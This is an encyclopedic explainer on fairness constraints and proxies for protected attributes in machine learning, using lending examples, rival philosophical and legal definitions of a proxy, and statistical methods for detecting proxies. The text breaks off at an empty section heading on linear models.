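# Fairness constraints and proxies for protected attributes in machine learning

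## How a model sorts people, and why hiding an attribute does not remove it

A fairness constraint is a condition that developers place on a machine learning model so that its predictions or decisions do not differ, in some precisely defined way, between groups such as men and women. A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for membership in one of those groups. The simplest constraint is to keep group membership out of the data, but this achieves little because the model can still use proxies. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals all use models to sort people, and computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers argue over how they do it. Much of that argument dates from 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that the tool had wrongly flagged Black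 defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that COMPAS does not base its predictions on race.

### From past cases to a decision

These models come from supervised learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past cases with known outcomes. For example, a bank might have files on everyone who borrowed from it over the past ten years. Each file contains features, which are facts the bank knew when the person applied (income, length of credit history, postcode), and shows whether the person repaid. Repayment is the target, the outcome the bank wants to predict for new applicants, and its recorded value in each file is that file's label. Training searches for a function of the features whose outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022) explains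 that a feature is useful to a parole board only if the board can know it before deciding, whereas the label (reconviction within five years) takes five years to arrive.

Training usually yields a score, a number between 0 and 1, and not a bare yes or no. Write $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the target, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The best possible score is then

$$r(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

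the share of people with exactly the features $x$ who repay. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares this to a lookup table with a row for every combination of features. No bank has enough past borrowers to fill all the rows, so training approximates them.

The bank turns scores into decisions by approving everyone above a threshold. If a repaid loan earns the bank $g$ and a default costs it $l$, lending to someone with score $r$ makes money on average when $rg > (1-r)l$, that is, when $r > l/(g+l)$. The most profitable threshold is therefore $l/(g+l)$, which is one half when the gain and loss are equal and two thirds when a default costs twice what a repayment earns.

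Acting on a prediction often changes the outcome, but all of this assumes that it doesn't. If a college flags a student as likely to drop out and then sends a tutor, the tutoring may keep the student enrolled and make the prediction wrong.

### Two groups of borrowers

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or morality restricts as a basis for treating people differently. *Classification* lists race, sex (which extends to sexual orientation), religion, disability status and place of birth among the attributes protected by US law. Suppose one such attribute divides a bank's 2,000 loan applicants into two groups of 1,000, A and B. The bank's model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and everyone who scores 0.8 gets a loan.

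| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | approve | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| A | 0.2 | refuse | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| **A, total** | | | **1,000** | **500** | **500** |
| B | 0.8 | approve | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| B | 0.2 | refuse | 750 | 150 | 600 |
| **B, total** | | | **1,000** | **350** | **650** |

A real bank could not fill in the last two columns completely, because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The example assumes the bank knows this so that the arithmetic is exact.

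The base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. For repayment, it is 50% in group A and 35% in group B. Three other quantities describe how well the decisions fit the outcomes, and they are easiest to compute first for all 2,000 applicants together. The bank approves 600 of the 850 people who repay, so the true positive rate is about 71%. It approves 150 of the 1,150 who default, so the false positive rate is 13%. Of the 750 people it approves, 600 repay, so the positive predictive value is 80%. People often confuse the true positive rate with the positive predictive value because both have the same numerator, the 600 approved applicants who repay, but the true positive rate divides it by everyone who repays and the positive predictive value divides it by everyone who gets a loan.

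"Positive" here means repayment. Models that predict default often treat default as the positive class, so a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but whom the bank turns away. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion, and it helps to check which outcome a lending paper counts as positive before reading its numbers.

A score of 0.8 means that four fifths of the 750 people who have it repay, but we can't tell from the score whether any particular one of them will.

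### Deleting the column

The bank in the example approves half of group A and a quarter of group B. A critic who suspects discrimination may demand that it delete the group column from its data. Leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs and doing nothing else is called fairness through unawareness, or sometimes blindness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of removing gender and ethnicity from résumés in hiring. This remedy prevents a model from using group membership itself to mark people down. Sharma (2026), of the US lender Upstart, describes it in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* as the typical way for lenders to limit disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

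Deleting the group label would not change any of the bank's decisions about the 2,000 applicants. High scorers repay four times in five and low scorers once in five, whichever group they come from, so the label doesn't improve predictions once the bank has the score. But the scores still partly reveal who belongs to which group. Two thirds of the approved applicants belong to group A (500 of 750), and three fifths of the refused ones belong to group B (750 of 1,250). Someone who saw only the scores and guessed A for every high one and B for every low one would be right 1,250 times out of 2,000, or 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

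In that mild case, group membership adds nothing to the prediction. Often it does add something, because the groups differ in ways that the other features miss. Any feature that correlates with group membership then also helps to predict the target, and training gives it weight because doing so reduces error, whether or not anyone intends this. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a bank with twenty years of loan records that contain no information on skin colour. A model trained on the records learns that people from one postcode tend to default, and the bank refuses applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals fall mostly on one group.

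Computer scientists call it redundant encoding when other features in the data also contain the protected attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it in a "catalog of evils" as a successful attack on blindness, the approach of ignoring the protected attribute. The paper gives redlining as a familiar example, the old practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or people of color. A newer example comes from Facebook, where deleting the fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in almost surely does not hide that he is gay, since a 2009 study had already predicted whether men were gay from the sexual orientation of their male friends.

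*Classification* makes the stronger claim that when there are very many features, the protected attribute is generally redundant. If a model used the attribute and then lost it, retraining would produce essentially the same function from the remaining features. The chapter gives the example of a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA, which is possible only because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry correlates with income in a country like the United States. Removing a few genetic markers would not hide ancestry, because the information is spread across many.

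### How weak cues add up

A postcode is a single strong cue that a bank could drop, but weak cues are harder to deal with. In another example from *Classification*, visiting the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to tell anyone's gender by. But a browsing history contains many visits to sites with similarly weak correlations, and a model can combine them to predict gender.

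Weak cues about group membership add up quickly. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each cue is present in 60% of A and 40% of B, independently of the other cues within each group. The initial odds that a person belongs to A are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each cue that is present multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each cue that is absent divides them by 1.5. Someone with $k$ more cues present than absent therefore has odds of $1.5^k$ to 1 of belonging to A. At $k = 1$, the probability is 60%. At $k = 10$, the odds are about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

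Few people are that lopsided when there are only a handful of cues. The best guess for anyone is whichever group most of the cues point to, and with an odd number $n$ of cues that guess is right with probability

$$\sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\; 0.4^{\,n-j}.$$

This comes to 60% for one cue, 68% for five, 85% for 25 and 98% for 101. A reviewer who checked the 101 features one at a time would probably approve them all, even though together they nearly restore the deleted column.

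The calculation assumes that the cues are independent of one another within each group. Real cues overlap, since people who visit one craft site tend to visit others, so the guess improves more slowly as cues are added. A hundred copies of the same cue would leave the guess at 60%. The figures therefore show a favourable case for anyone trying to recover the group, but modern datasets contain enough cues to make up for the overlap.

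Features do not always add up in this way. Tschantz observes that the language people speak at home is a much stronger sign of being an immigrant once one knows which country they live in. In the extreme case, two features that each carry no information about the attribute alone can together determine it. This happens if the attribute is 0 or 1, one feature is a fair coin toss, and the other records whether the toss matches the attribute.

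There is evidence of this from lending. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, a 2022 paper on US fair lending rules, reports a test in which the legal scholar Talia Gillis trained a model to predict race from the variables in US mortgage-disclosure records. Together, the variables predicted race better than zip code did. Gillis concluded that regulators should stop trying to eliminate proxies one at a time and measure the model's outcomes instead. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, a 2025 study of loan pricing, found a similar problem in language models, which still set different interest rates when the only hint of race was the university an applicant had attended.

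Deleting the carriers along with the attribute can make a model less accurate, because the carriers are often good predictors. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a company that estimated which workers would soon quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Evolv knew that distance could track race because neighbourhoods are segregated, so it gave the predictor up, but other companies kept using it.

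Unawareness can still work when a model uses a short list of features chosen to be roughly independent of one another. The other features may then not encode the protected attribute well, so deleting it removes it. But removing it is not always an improvement. The use of some medication legitimately depends on race, because race correlates with an unmeasured underlying cause, and *Classification* warns that forcing prescriptions to ignore this correlation can harm the patient.

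### Three things that go by the name "proxy"

So far, "proxy" has meant a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, as a postcode can for race. Researchers also use the word in two other senses, and all three appear in the same papers.

A recorded label may stand in for the outcome somebody cares about. A parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its files show only who was reconvicted, which leaves out offenders who escaped conviction and includes some innocent people. Tschantz grants that one could call this "proxying" but sets it aside as a separate problem. The problem is worse for employers, because there is no natural way to measure a "good employee". Barocas and Selbst stress that someone has to define the term as a specific, measurable property, and reasonable people will disagree about which one. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an employer who chooses punctuality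 will mark down people who live far from work, who may well be poorer and more often of immigrant background. The choice of label can cause this even when none of the model's features is at fault.

A proxy can also be an estimate of group membership, which an analyst uses when the real data are missing. Lenders seldom observe an applicant's race, so those who want to check their models usually infer it, often from surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2014 report on this method, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, is cited in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023). These estimates are imperfect tools for auditing. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows by counterexample that a model can be fair between the estimated groups but unfair between the real ones.

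The meanings of "proxy" are easy to confuse because the same surname can fit more than one of them. As an input to the lending model, it may let the model treat people differently by ethnicity. The bank's compliance team can also use the surname to help check whether the model does so. From here on, "proxy" alone means a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected attribute.

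## What makes a feature a proxy

Saying that a proxy "stands in for" a protected attribute doesn't specify how the two must be related. A lender that dropped every feature with any link to race would have almost nothing left to predict with, so it needs to know which links matter. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that every proposed fix for racial proxies assumes something about how race relates to them. In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson (2024) argues that before considering any remedy, we need to establish what it means for an algorithm given only neutral features to decide on the basis of race.

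Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests the rival answers on a set of cases. Four of them are enough to tell the answers apart:

- A life insurer may not use genetic information. Its model charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
- A lender's model has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and it turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman calls this unintentional redlining.
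- A hiring model marks down graduates of women's colleges such as Wellesley.
- A university that may not consider race favours applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students.

The Facebook group, the zip code and the women's college seem like proxies to many people, and a good definition should explain why. People disagree more about the first-generation preference. A July 2025 memorandum from US Attorney General Pam Bondi treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies when an institution adopts them to favour a protected group, while some legal scholars, including Hellman, defend such policies.

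### Correlation

Under the simplest definition, a feature is a proxy for an attribute whenever the two correlate, so that knowing the feature changes how likely the attribute is. All four cases meet this definition, but Tschantz notes that almost any two interesting variables correlate. For example, a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele correlates with race. But a hospital that uses the test to predict sickle cell anaemia is using it for what it measures, and it would be odd to call it a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

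Requiring a strong correlation doesn't fix the definition. The size of a correlation depends on the population, and Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with the attribute in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or in the world as a whole. If a company markets its hiring tool worldwide but sells it mostly in Atlanta, it is unclear which population's correlation should count. Requiring a strong correlation can also exclude features that reveal the attribute. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job, half of them women, and 50 of the women went to a women's college. Having attended one identifies an applicant as a woman with certainty, yet the correlation coefficient between attendance and sex is only about 0.07, because nearly all the women went elsewhere.

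Anupam Datta and colleagues, whose definition Tschantz discusses, count a feature as a proxy only if the feature and the attribute each predict the other. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room a person uses is then a proxy for sex. The person's locker isn't, because a person's sex doesn't reveal which of many lockers they use. Datta and colleagues would answer that a model can work out the room from the locker, and that the room is then the proxy. Attendance at the women's college still doesn't meet the definition, because it gives almost no information about the sex of everyone who went elsewhere.

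### Where the predictive power comes from

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, look at why the feature is useful. For them, a neutral practice amounts to proxy discrimination when its usefulness derives "at least in part" from the fact that it burdens a protected group more than others. An analyst can check this by controlling for the attribute. Write $Z$ for the feature, $S$ for the protected attribute and $Y$ for the target. The feature works purely as a proxy if it helps to predict the target on its own but stops helping once the model has the attribute:

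$$P(Y \mid Z) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid Z, S) = P(Y \mid S).$$

In the original version of the Facebook case, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting insurance claims in a model that included each applicant's genetic risk. It is not a proxy for race, even if African Americans end up paying more, because it would still predict claims in a model that included race but not genetic risk. The correlation definition can't make this distinction, since membership correlates with both race and genetic information.

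In the lending example, the bank's scores partly reveal group membership, so they are a proxy for it under the correlation definition. But they are not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because controlling for group leaves them exactly as predictive as before.

Now suppose the bank also knows which side of a river each applicant lives on, and that 800 members of A and 200 members of B live on the north side. On both sides, 50% of A and 35% of B repay, so the side makes no difference within either group. Across all applicants, though, 47% of northerners repay and only 38% of southerners, because most northerners belong to A. The side of the river is a pure proxy, meaning that it predicts repayment only through its association with group membership.

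Most real features are predictive partly because they correlate with group membership and partly for other reasons. Suppose instead that 52% of A's northerners and 42% of its southerners repay, compared with 43% and 33% in B. The overall gap between north and south is then 15.4 percentage points, and controlling for group reduces it to 10. About a third of the feature's predictive power therefore came through group membership.

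Zip codes resemble this mixed case. Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's definition leaves them out, because a zip code also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment in a model that controlled for race. The objection works if the predictive power has to come *only* from the link with the attribute, which is how Hellman reads the definition. But Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so a zip code qualifies as long as some of its power comes through race. A great many other features would also qualify under this looser wording, because they would lose a little predictive power in a model that controlled for race.

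A feature can also be a proxy in one model but not in another, depending on what other data each model has. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so an insurer's model without genetic data will always predict better with substitutes such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. If a model has records of sudden stops, stand-ins for sex may no longer improve its predictions. Prince and Schwarcz also imagine an employer with a legitimate reason to hire tall people but no data on height. Its model might infer sex from Netflix viewing, because sex predicts height. Once the employer adds height to the data, viewing habits no longer help for that purpose.

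### Past injustice and present intention

Hellman proposed, and then criticised, a historical definition under which a feature is a proxy for an attribute if the two correlate because of past discrimination or injustice. Zip codes fit this definition well. Attendance at a women's college plausibly fits it too, since many of these colleges opened when others refused women.

On Johnson's definition, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group, whether or not it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose lenders denied credit to a district decades ago because its residents were Black. The buildings decayed, prices fell, and people of every race have since moved in, so an address there no longer helps predict a resident's race. A model that marks down the address still picks out these residents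 because of the old discrimination, so the address would be a proxy for race on Johnson's definition. Tschantz thinks the word "proxy" is inappropriate for a feature that can't be used to recover the attribute. Ordinary usage seems to favour Tschantz here, because the model burdens the district's white residents as much as its Black ones. The old discrimination may still be a reason to object to the model, but that objection is different from saying that the address is a proxy for race.

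The Facebook group is a difficult case for both historical definitions because, as Hellman points out, people with a genetic disease and their families and friends would seek one another out even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

According to Johnson, a feature can be a proxy without anyone choosing it deliberately. In her subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", the second "intentional" has the philosophers' sense of being about something. US constitutional law, however, does require deliberate choice. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in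 spite of" it. Hellman restates this rule as a definition, under which a feature is a proxy only if the decision-maker chose it for its correlation with the protected attribute.

Original redlining meets this condition. According to Prince and Schwarcz, many lenders and insurers adopted it in the mid-twentieth century to exclude Black customers after the law prohibited the use of race. The modern lender with the zip code model, the insurer and the employer had no such aim. Hellman concludes that machine learning would involve almost no proxies on this definition.

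| Case | Correlation | Source of predictive power | Past injustice | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group, for genetic risk | yes | yes | no | no |
| Zip code, for race | yes | in part | yes | no |
| Women's college, for sex | yes, though the coefficient is small | yes, if its graduates did no worse than other women | plausibly | no |
| First-generation status, for race | yes | yes, since the university values it for its link with race | plausibly | yes |

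First-generation status is the only case on which all four definitions roughly agree, but people also disagree most about what should follow from calling it a proxy.

### Capacity and use

Tschantz breaks the definitions into parts and finds that they combine the same few relationships. Proxy capacity is how well the attribute can be recovered from the feature. Proxy use means that changing the feature's value while keeping the other inputs fixed changes the model's output for at least one person, though there are several other ways to define "use" precisely. Many authors also assume that the model does not use the attribute itself. Finally, bottom-line impact is a correlation between the attribute and the resulting decisions. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, apply the term "proxy discrimination" to discriminatory effects that arise even when an algorithm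 has no information about sensitive characteristics. In Tschantz's terms, this is bottom-line impact without use of the attribute.

Three further relationships are causal. Proxy use is consequential if it produces the bottom-line impact. A model's use of zip code is not consequential if some other input causes the gap between groups. Use is capacity-induced if the model relies on the feature because the feature reveals the attribute, which is the core of Prince and Schwarcz's definition. A feature substitutes for the attribute if the model uses the feature because it is not allowed to use the attribute.

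Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together, but Tschantz shows that either can occur without the other. Some training methods give weight to every available feature that correlates with the target. Such a method may use a zip code because of its link with race, but it would have used the zip code even with race in the data, so there is no substitution. The opposite can happen when a feature and an attribute both predict the target but don't correlate with each other. If either one alone makes the model accurate enough, and the feature costs more to collect, the model will use the feature only when the attribute is unavailable. This is substitution without capacity-induced use, because the feature carries no information about the attribute.

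Tschantz finds no set of these relationships that is clearly necessary and sufficient for a feature to be a proxy. The term fits better as more of them hold, and as they hold more strongly, but there is no cut-off. A rule against proxy discrimination as such would have to use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) uses capacity and use to build a two-step test for direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, because courts need a yes-or-no answer. A claimant must show capacity, meaning that the model contains a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected attribute. The claimant must also show use, meaning that the model applied this criterion and that the claimant fared worse as a result. Capacity alone is not enough. For example, face photographs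 can almost certainly reveal skin colour, but a particular face recognition system trained on them may never use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

For the capacity step, British courts require an exact correspondence in one direction, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, but not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule met this test because it disadvantaged only men, namely those aged 60 to 64. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat looser, and courts in both systems often ask whether the claimant would have done better "but for" the attribute. A combination of features can also meet the test. For example, if a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year, attendance identifies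 men only when combined with a high enough age.

Under the British test, attendance at a women's college would count as a proxy for sex even though the correlation coefficient is small, because a rule that marks down the college's graduates disadvantages only women. The zip code would not count as a proxy, because the lender also turns away white residents. Neither would membership in the Facebook group if healthy relatives join it.

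On the use step, Weerts and colleagues warn against relying on "but for" alone. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She argued that none of it would have happened but for her sex. The tribunal held that he dismissed her because of the break-up and that her sex was only part of the background. Weerts and colleagues suggest asking whether the proxy had a significant influence on the outcome. Their test covers only the clearest cases, and a model that passes it may still discriminate in other ways.

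### Hellman's argument that the question is a moral one

Hellman holds that the search for the correct definition has gone wrong because it leaves out what the word is for. The argument runs as follows:

1. People use "proxy" for several real relationships between a feature and an attribute, and there are no grounds for declaring one of them the true meaning.
2. When people ask whether a feature is a proxy, what they mostly want to know is whether to judge a decision based on it as if it were based on the attribute.
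3. The answer depends on what discrimination is and on why some attributes deserve special protection.
4. A theory of proxies therefore needs a theory of discrimination and of what makes it wrong.

Under the second premise, the use of a proxy can still be justified. Decisions based on race or sex need a strong justification, which they occasionally have, and decisions based on a proxy must meet the same standard. A defender of the *Feeney* ruling can therefore agree that veteran status was a proxy for sex in a descriptive sense, because nearly all veterans were men, but deny that the law should have treated the preference for veterans as a preference for men.

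Hellman supports the third premise with an analogy to proxy voting. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting and signs a form that lets Paul vote for her, Paul is her proxy regardless of any correlation between the two. If the rules instead let the club's president pick Sarah's stand-in and gave Sarah no say over the vote, the stand-in would formally be her proxy, but not in the sense that matters, because a vote is meant to express the voter's own choice. What makes a good voting proxy depends on the purpose of voting, and Hellman argues that discrimination works the same way.

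People disagree about what discrimination is. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring, but unconsciously rates Jamal's application lower because Jamal is Black. On what the philosopher Lily Hu calls the reasons view, Jack doesn't discriminate by race, because race was not a reason he acted on. On the causes view he does, because race caused the lower rating. The reasons view is compatible only with the definition of a proxy based on intention. A machine learning system has no reasons, so it would have proxies only if a person told it to find them. The causes view is compatible with all three definitions, based on statistics, history and intention, so choosing among them also requires explaining why race and sex are protected attributes.

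Accounts of that kind lead to opposite conclusions. Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws against using predictive traits exist to prevent certain outcomes for protected groups, and that how those outcomes come about is secondary. On this view, a feature that reproduces the outcomes defeats the law as much as the trait itself would. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose 1997 article Tschantz summarises, think such laws partly serve to stop the open use of race from reinforcing hostile attitudes. They hesitate to condemn a proxy while it goes unnoticed, because it does not have this effect. *Learning to Discriminate*, on criminal sentencing, similarly says that, on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, a tool that learns a perfect proxy for race would probably be worse than one with an imperfect proxy.

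Hellman's own view combines the causes view with the idea that race and sex are protected because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. On her view, a feature is a proxy if the attribute is among the causes of the decision and if using the feature expresses something similar to using the attribute. Attendance at Wellesley qualifies because it is widely known as a women's college, and shutting out its graduates expresses much the same as shutting out women. The zip code is a less clear case, but the public memory of redlining makes it a plausible proxy for race. First-generation status does not qualify, even though the university chose it for its link with race, because favouring such applicants is much less likely to demean anyone. All four descriptive definitions, by contrast, tend to count it as a proxy.

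### Objections

The first premise is open to challenge. Johnson thinks one descriptive account is correct and uses moral reactions to find it. On this method, if a case feels dubious, there is probably a significant link between the feature and the protected group. Hellman replies that a method based on moral reactions may be tracking the moral concept instead. That is a reason for doubt, but it isn't decisive, because moral unease could be evidence of a purely historical relationship, just as pain is evidence of injury even though injury is not a kind of pain.

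Hellman does not apply the expressive view to the Facebook group, and it isn't obvious what a higher premium for members of a support group expresses, or whether it demeans them. Someone who thinks insurers should not use genetic data because it is unfair to make people pay for bad luck would call membership a proxy without asking what the premium expresses. Hellman's general argument allows for this, since it does not depend on the expressive view. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it contains a proxy, which is awkward for an engineer who has to remove proxies.

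Hu objects that the feature and the attribute are not always separate things. On Hu's account, some of the features that a model finds correlated with being Black are part of what being Black socially consists in. A model that uses those features is acting on race itself, so "proxy" is the wrong word for them. Hellman answers that the distinction often makes no practical difference. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the refusal deserves the same scrutiny whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or a part of it.

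The answer works only where both theories apply to the feature, and Hellman concedes that some features may be part of race on an account like Hu's without qualifying as proxies. Zip codes could be an example. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, a lender that uses zip codes is using race, whatever the practice expresses. On Hellman's view, the same lender would no longer count as using race if the public forgot about redlining.

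## How proxies are detected

Proxy capacity and proxy use can both be measured, though whether a feature deserves to be called a proxy may be a moral question. To test for capacity, a lender needs its data and some record or estimate of who belongs to which group, and testing for use also requires access to the model.

### Measuring capacity across everyone

The simplest tests measure the correlation or mutual information between each feature and the protected attribute. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it detects relationships of any shape. Weerts and colleagues computed it for the Adult dataset, which contains 1994 US census records on 48,842 people and is widely used to test fairness methods. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (interchangeable), the feature most closely tied to sex was a person's relationship to the householder,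 at 0.271. All but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives were women. The score is still low because more than half the people in the data fall into other categories, such as "own child", which are much less informative about sex.

Features can also reveal a protected attribute in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures this by training a second model to predict the attribute from all the other features and reporting its AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. In the lending example, the AUC for recovering group A from the bank's scores is 0.625. Weerts and colleagues recommend that the second model be of the same type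 as the deployed one, because a linear model might miss a pattern that the lender's decision tree can exploit.

All these measures average over the whole population, so they can miss a feature that reveals the protected attribute with certainty for a few people. Among the 10,000 job applicants in the women's college example, the AUC for predicting sex from attendance is 0.505, hardly better than guessing. A flexible model could still learn to give the college's 50 graduates lower scores.

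### Testing the most revealing region

Sharma proposed a test that uses a feature's most revealing values instead of an average. The analyst divides the feature's values into regions. Each category of a categorical feature can be a region, and a numerical feature such as income can be cut into ten bands with equal numbers of people. The bands can't be too narrow, because a band with only one person always consists entirely of one group. The analyst estimates a protected group's share of the people in each region and calls the feature a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold $T$.

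The threshold has to depend on the size of the group. A region's Bayes factor is the number of times more common the region is among members of the group than among non-members. Multiplying it by the odds that a random person is a member gives the odds for someone in the region. With a fixed cut-off of 95%, a region needs a Bayes factor of 19 if the group makes up half the population, about 614 if it makes up 3%, and only 4.75 if it makes up 80%. Hardly any feature would count as a proxy for a small minority. Sharma therefore fixes the Bayes factor $b$ and works out the threshold from it and the group's population share $\pi$:

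$$T = \frac{b\pi}{1-\pi+b\pi}.$$

With $b = 19$, the threshold is 37% for a group that makes up 3% of the population, 95% for one that makes up half, and 98.7% for one that makes up 80%.

In the lending example, living north of the river has a Bayes factor of 4 for group A, so it passes Sharma's test at $b = 19$. Yet it is a pure proxy by Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because it predicts repayment only through group membership. The test ignores the target. Sharma counts this as an advantage because a feature's status then stays the same across prediction tasks, but it also means the test can't show why a feature is useful.

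Sharma compared the test with standard measures on synthetic data in which the group made up 20% of the population and the threshold was 82.6%. These are the results for three features, each built to contain a region with a Bayes factor of 40:

| Feature | Largest group share | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises smoothly with the feature | 89% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Group concentrated in one tenth of the range | 86% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
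| Yes-or-no feature, "yes" for 1% of people | 85% | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Only the largest share exposes all three features as proxies. The second feature was easy to detect, though, because the range of values that reveals group membership almost exactly matched one of the test's ten bands. If that range had been split equally between two bands, the group's share of each would have been about 52%, and the test would have missed it. Sharma suggests avoiding this by sliding overlapping windows along the feature, but this requires many more comparisons and produces more false alarms to correct for.

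On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged work in private households. Only 242 people held that job, and its mutual information with sex is 0.004, but 94% of them were women. For the category "Asian or Pacific Islander", the test flagged birth in China, India, Vietnam and several other countries. Birth in the United States has higher mutual information with the category than any of these, although only 1% of US-born people belong to it.

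A fixed Bayes factor can give odd results for very small and very large groups. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the race category "other", which makes up 0.8% of the data, even though four fifths of the people born there were not in that category. It flagged no proxies for white people, because at least 99.1% of the people sharing a feature value would have had to be white. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, which include a way to adjust flagged features instead of deleting them.

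### Looking inside the model

A feature with a high capacity to predict a protected attribute does no harm if the model ignores it. One way to test whether the model uses a feature is to change only that feature for one person, rerun the model and see whether the output changes. Weerts and colleagues point out that this works well for a single feature but badly for a combination. For example, someone who changes the skin colour in a photograph can't be sure that nothing else has changed.

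Comparing outputs between groups can miss a proxy. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical shop that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest that they are pregnant. To disguise this, the shop also sends the adverts to customers who are not pregnant and never look at adverts. Receiving the adverts is then no longer associated with pregnancy, although the shop still infers pregnancy and acts on it.

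Datta and colleagues therefore search the model's internal calculations. They split the model into a part $C$, such as one condition in a decision tree, and the rest, which takes the result of $C$ as an input. The model makes proxy use of the attribute $S$ if some part passes a threshold on each of two measures. The first is association:

$$d(C,S) = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid S) + H(S \mid C)}{H(C,S)}.$$

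Here $H(C,S)$ is the total uncertainty about the pair, and $H(C \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about $C$ that remains once $S$ is known. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. The second measure, influence, is how often the final decision changes when the analyst replaces one person's result for $C$ with that of another person chosen at random. In the lending example, the bank's score has an association with group membership of only about 0.03, but its influence is 0.47, because two random applicants have different scores 47% of the time.

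The search checks every part of the model, so it finds every proxy use that fits the definition. Datta and colleagues tested it on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from the Adult data, with marital status withheld as the protected attribute. It found that the tree relied on relationship to the householder, which is nearly the same as marital status. When they deleted that feature and retrained the tree, the search found a new proxy, a condition that combined age, sex and investment losses. Their companion paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same definition to discrimination instead of privacy.

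Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. One is that a model whose inputs carry no information about the protected attribute never counts as using it. Another is that proxy use doesn't disappear when someone replaces an input with a formula that computes the same value from the other inputs. Their own definition examines the model's internals, so its results depend on how the model is written, and two models that make identical decisions about everyone can get different results. They assume that the company being audited isn't trying to evade the test. A company that was trying could exploit this dependence.

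### Proxies in linear models

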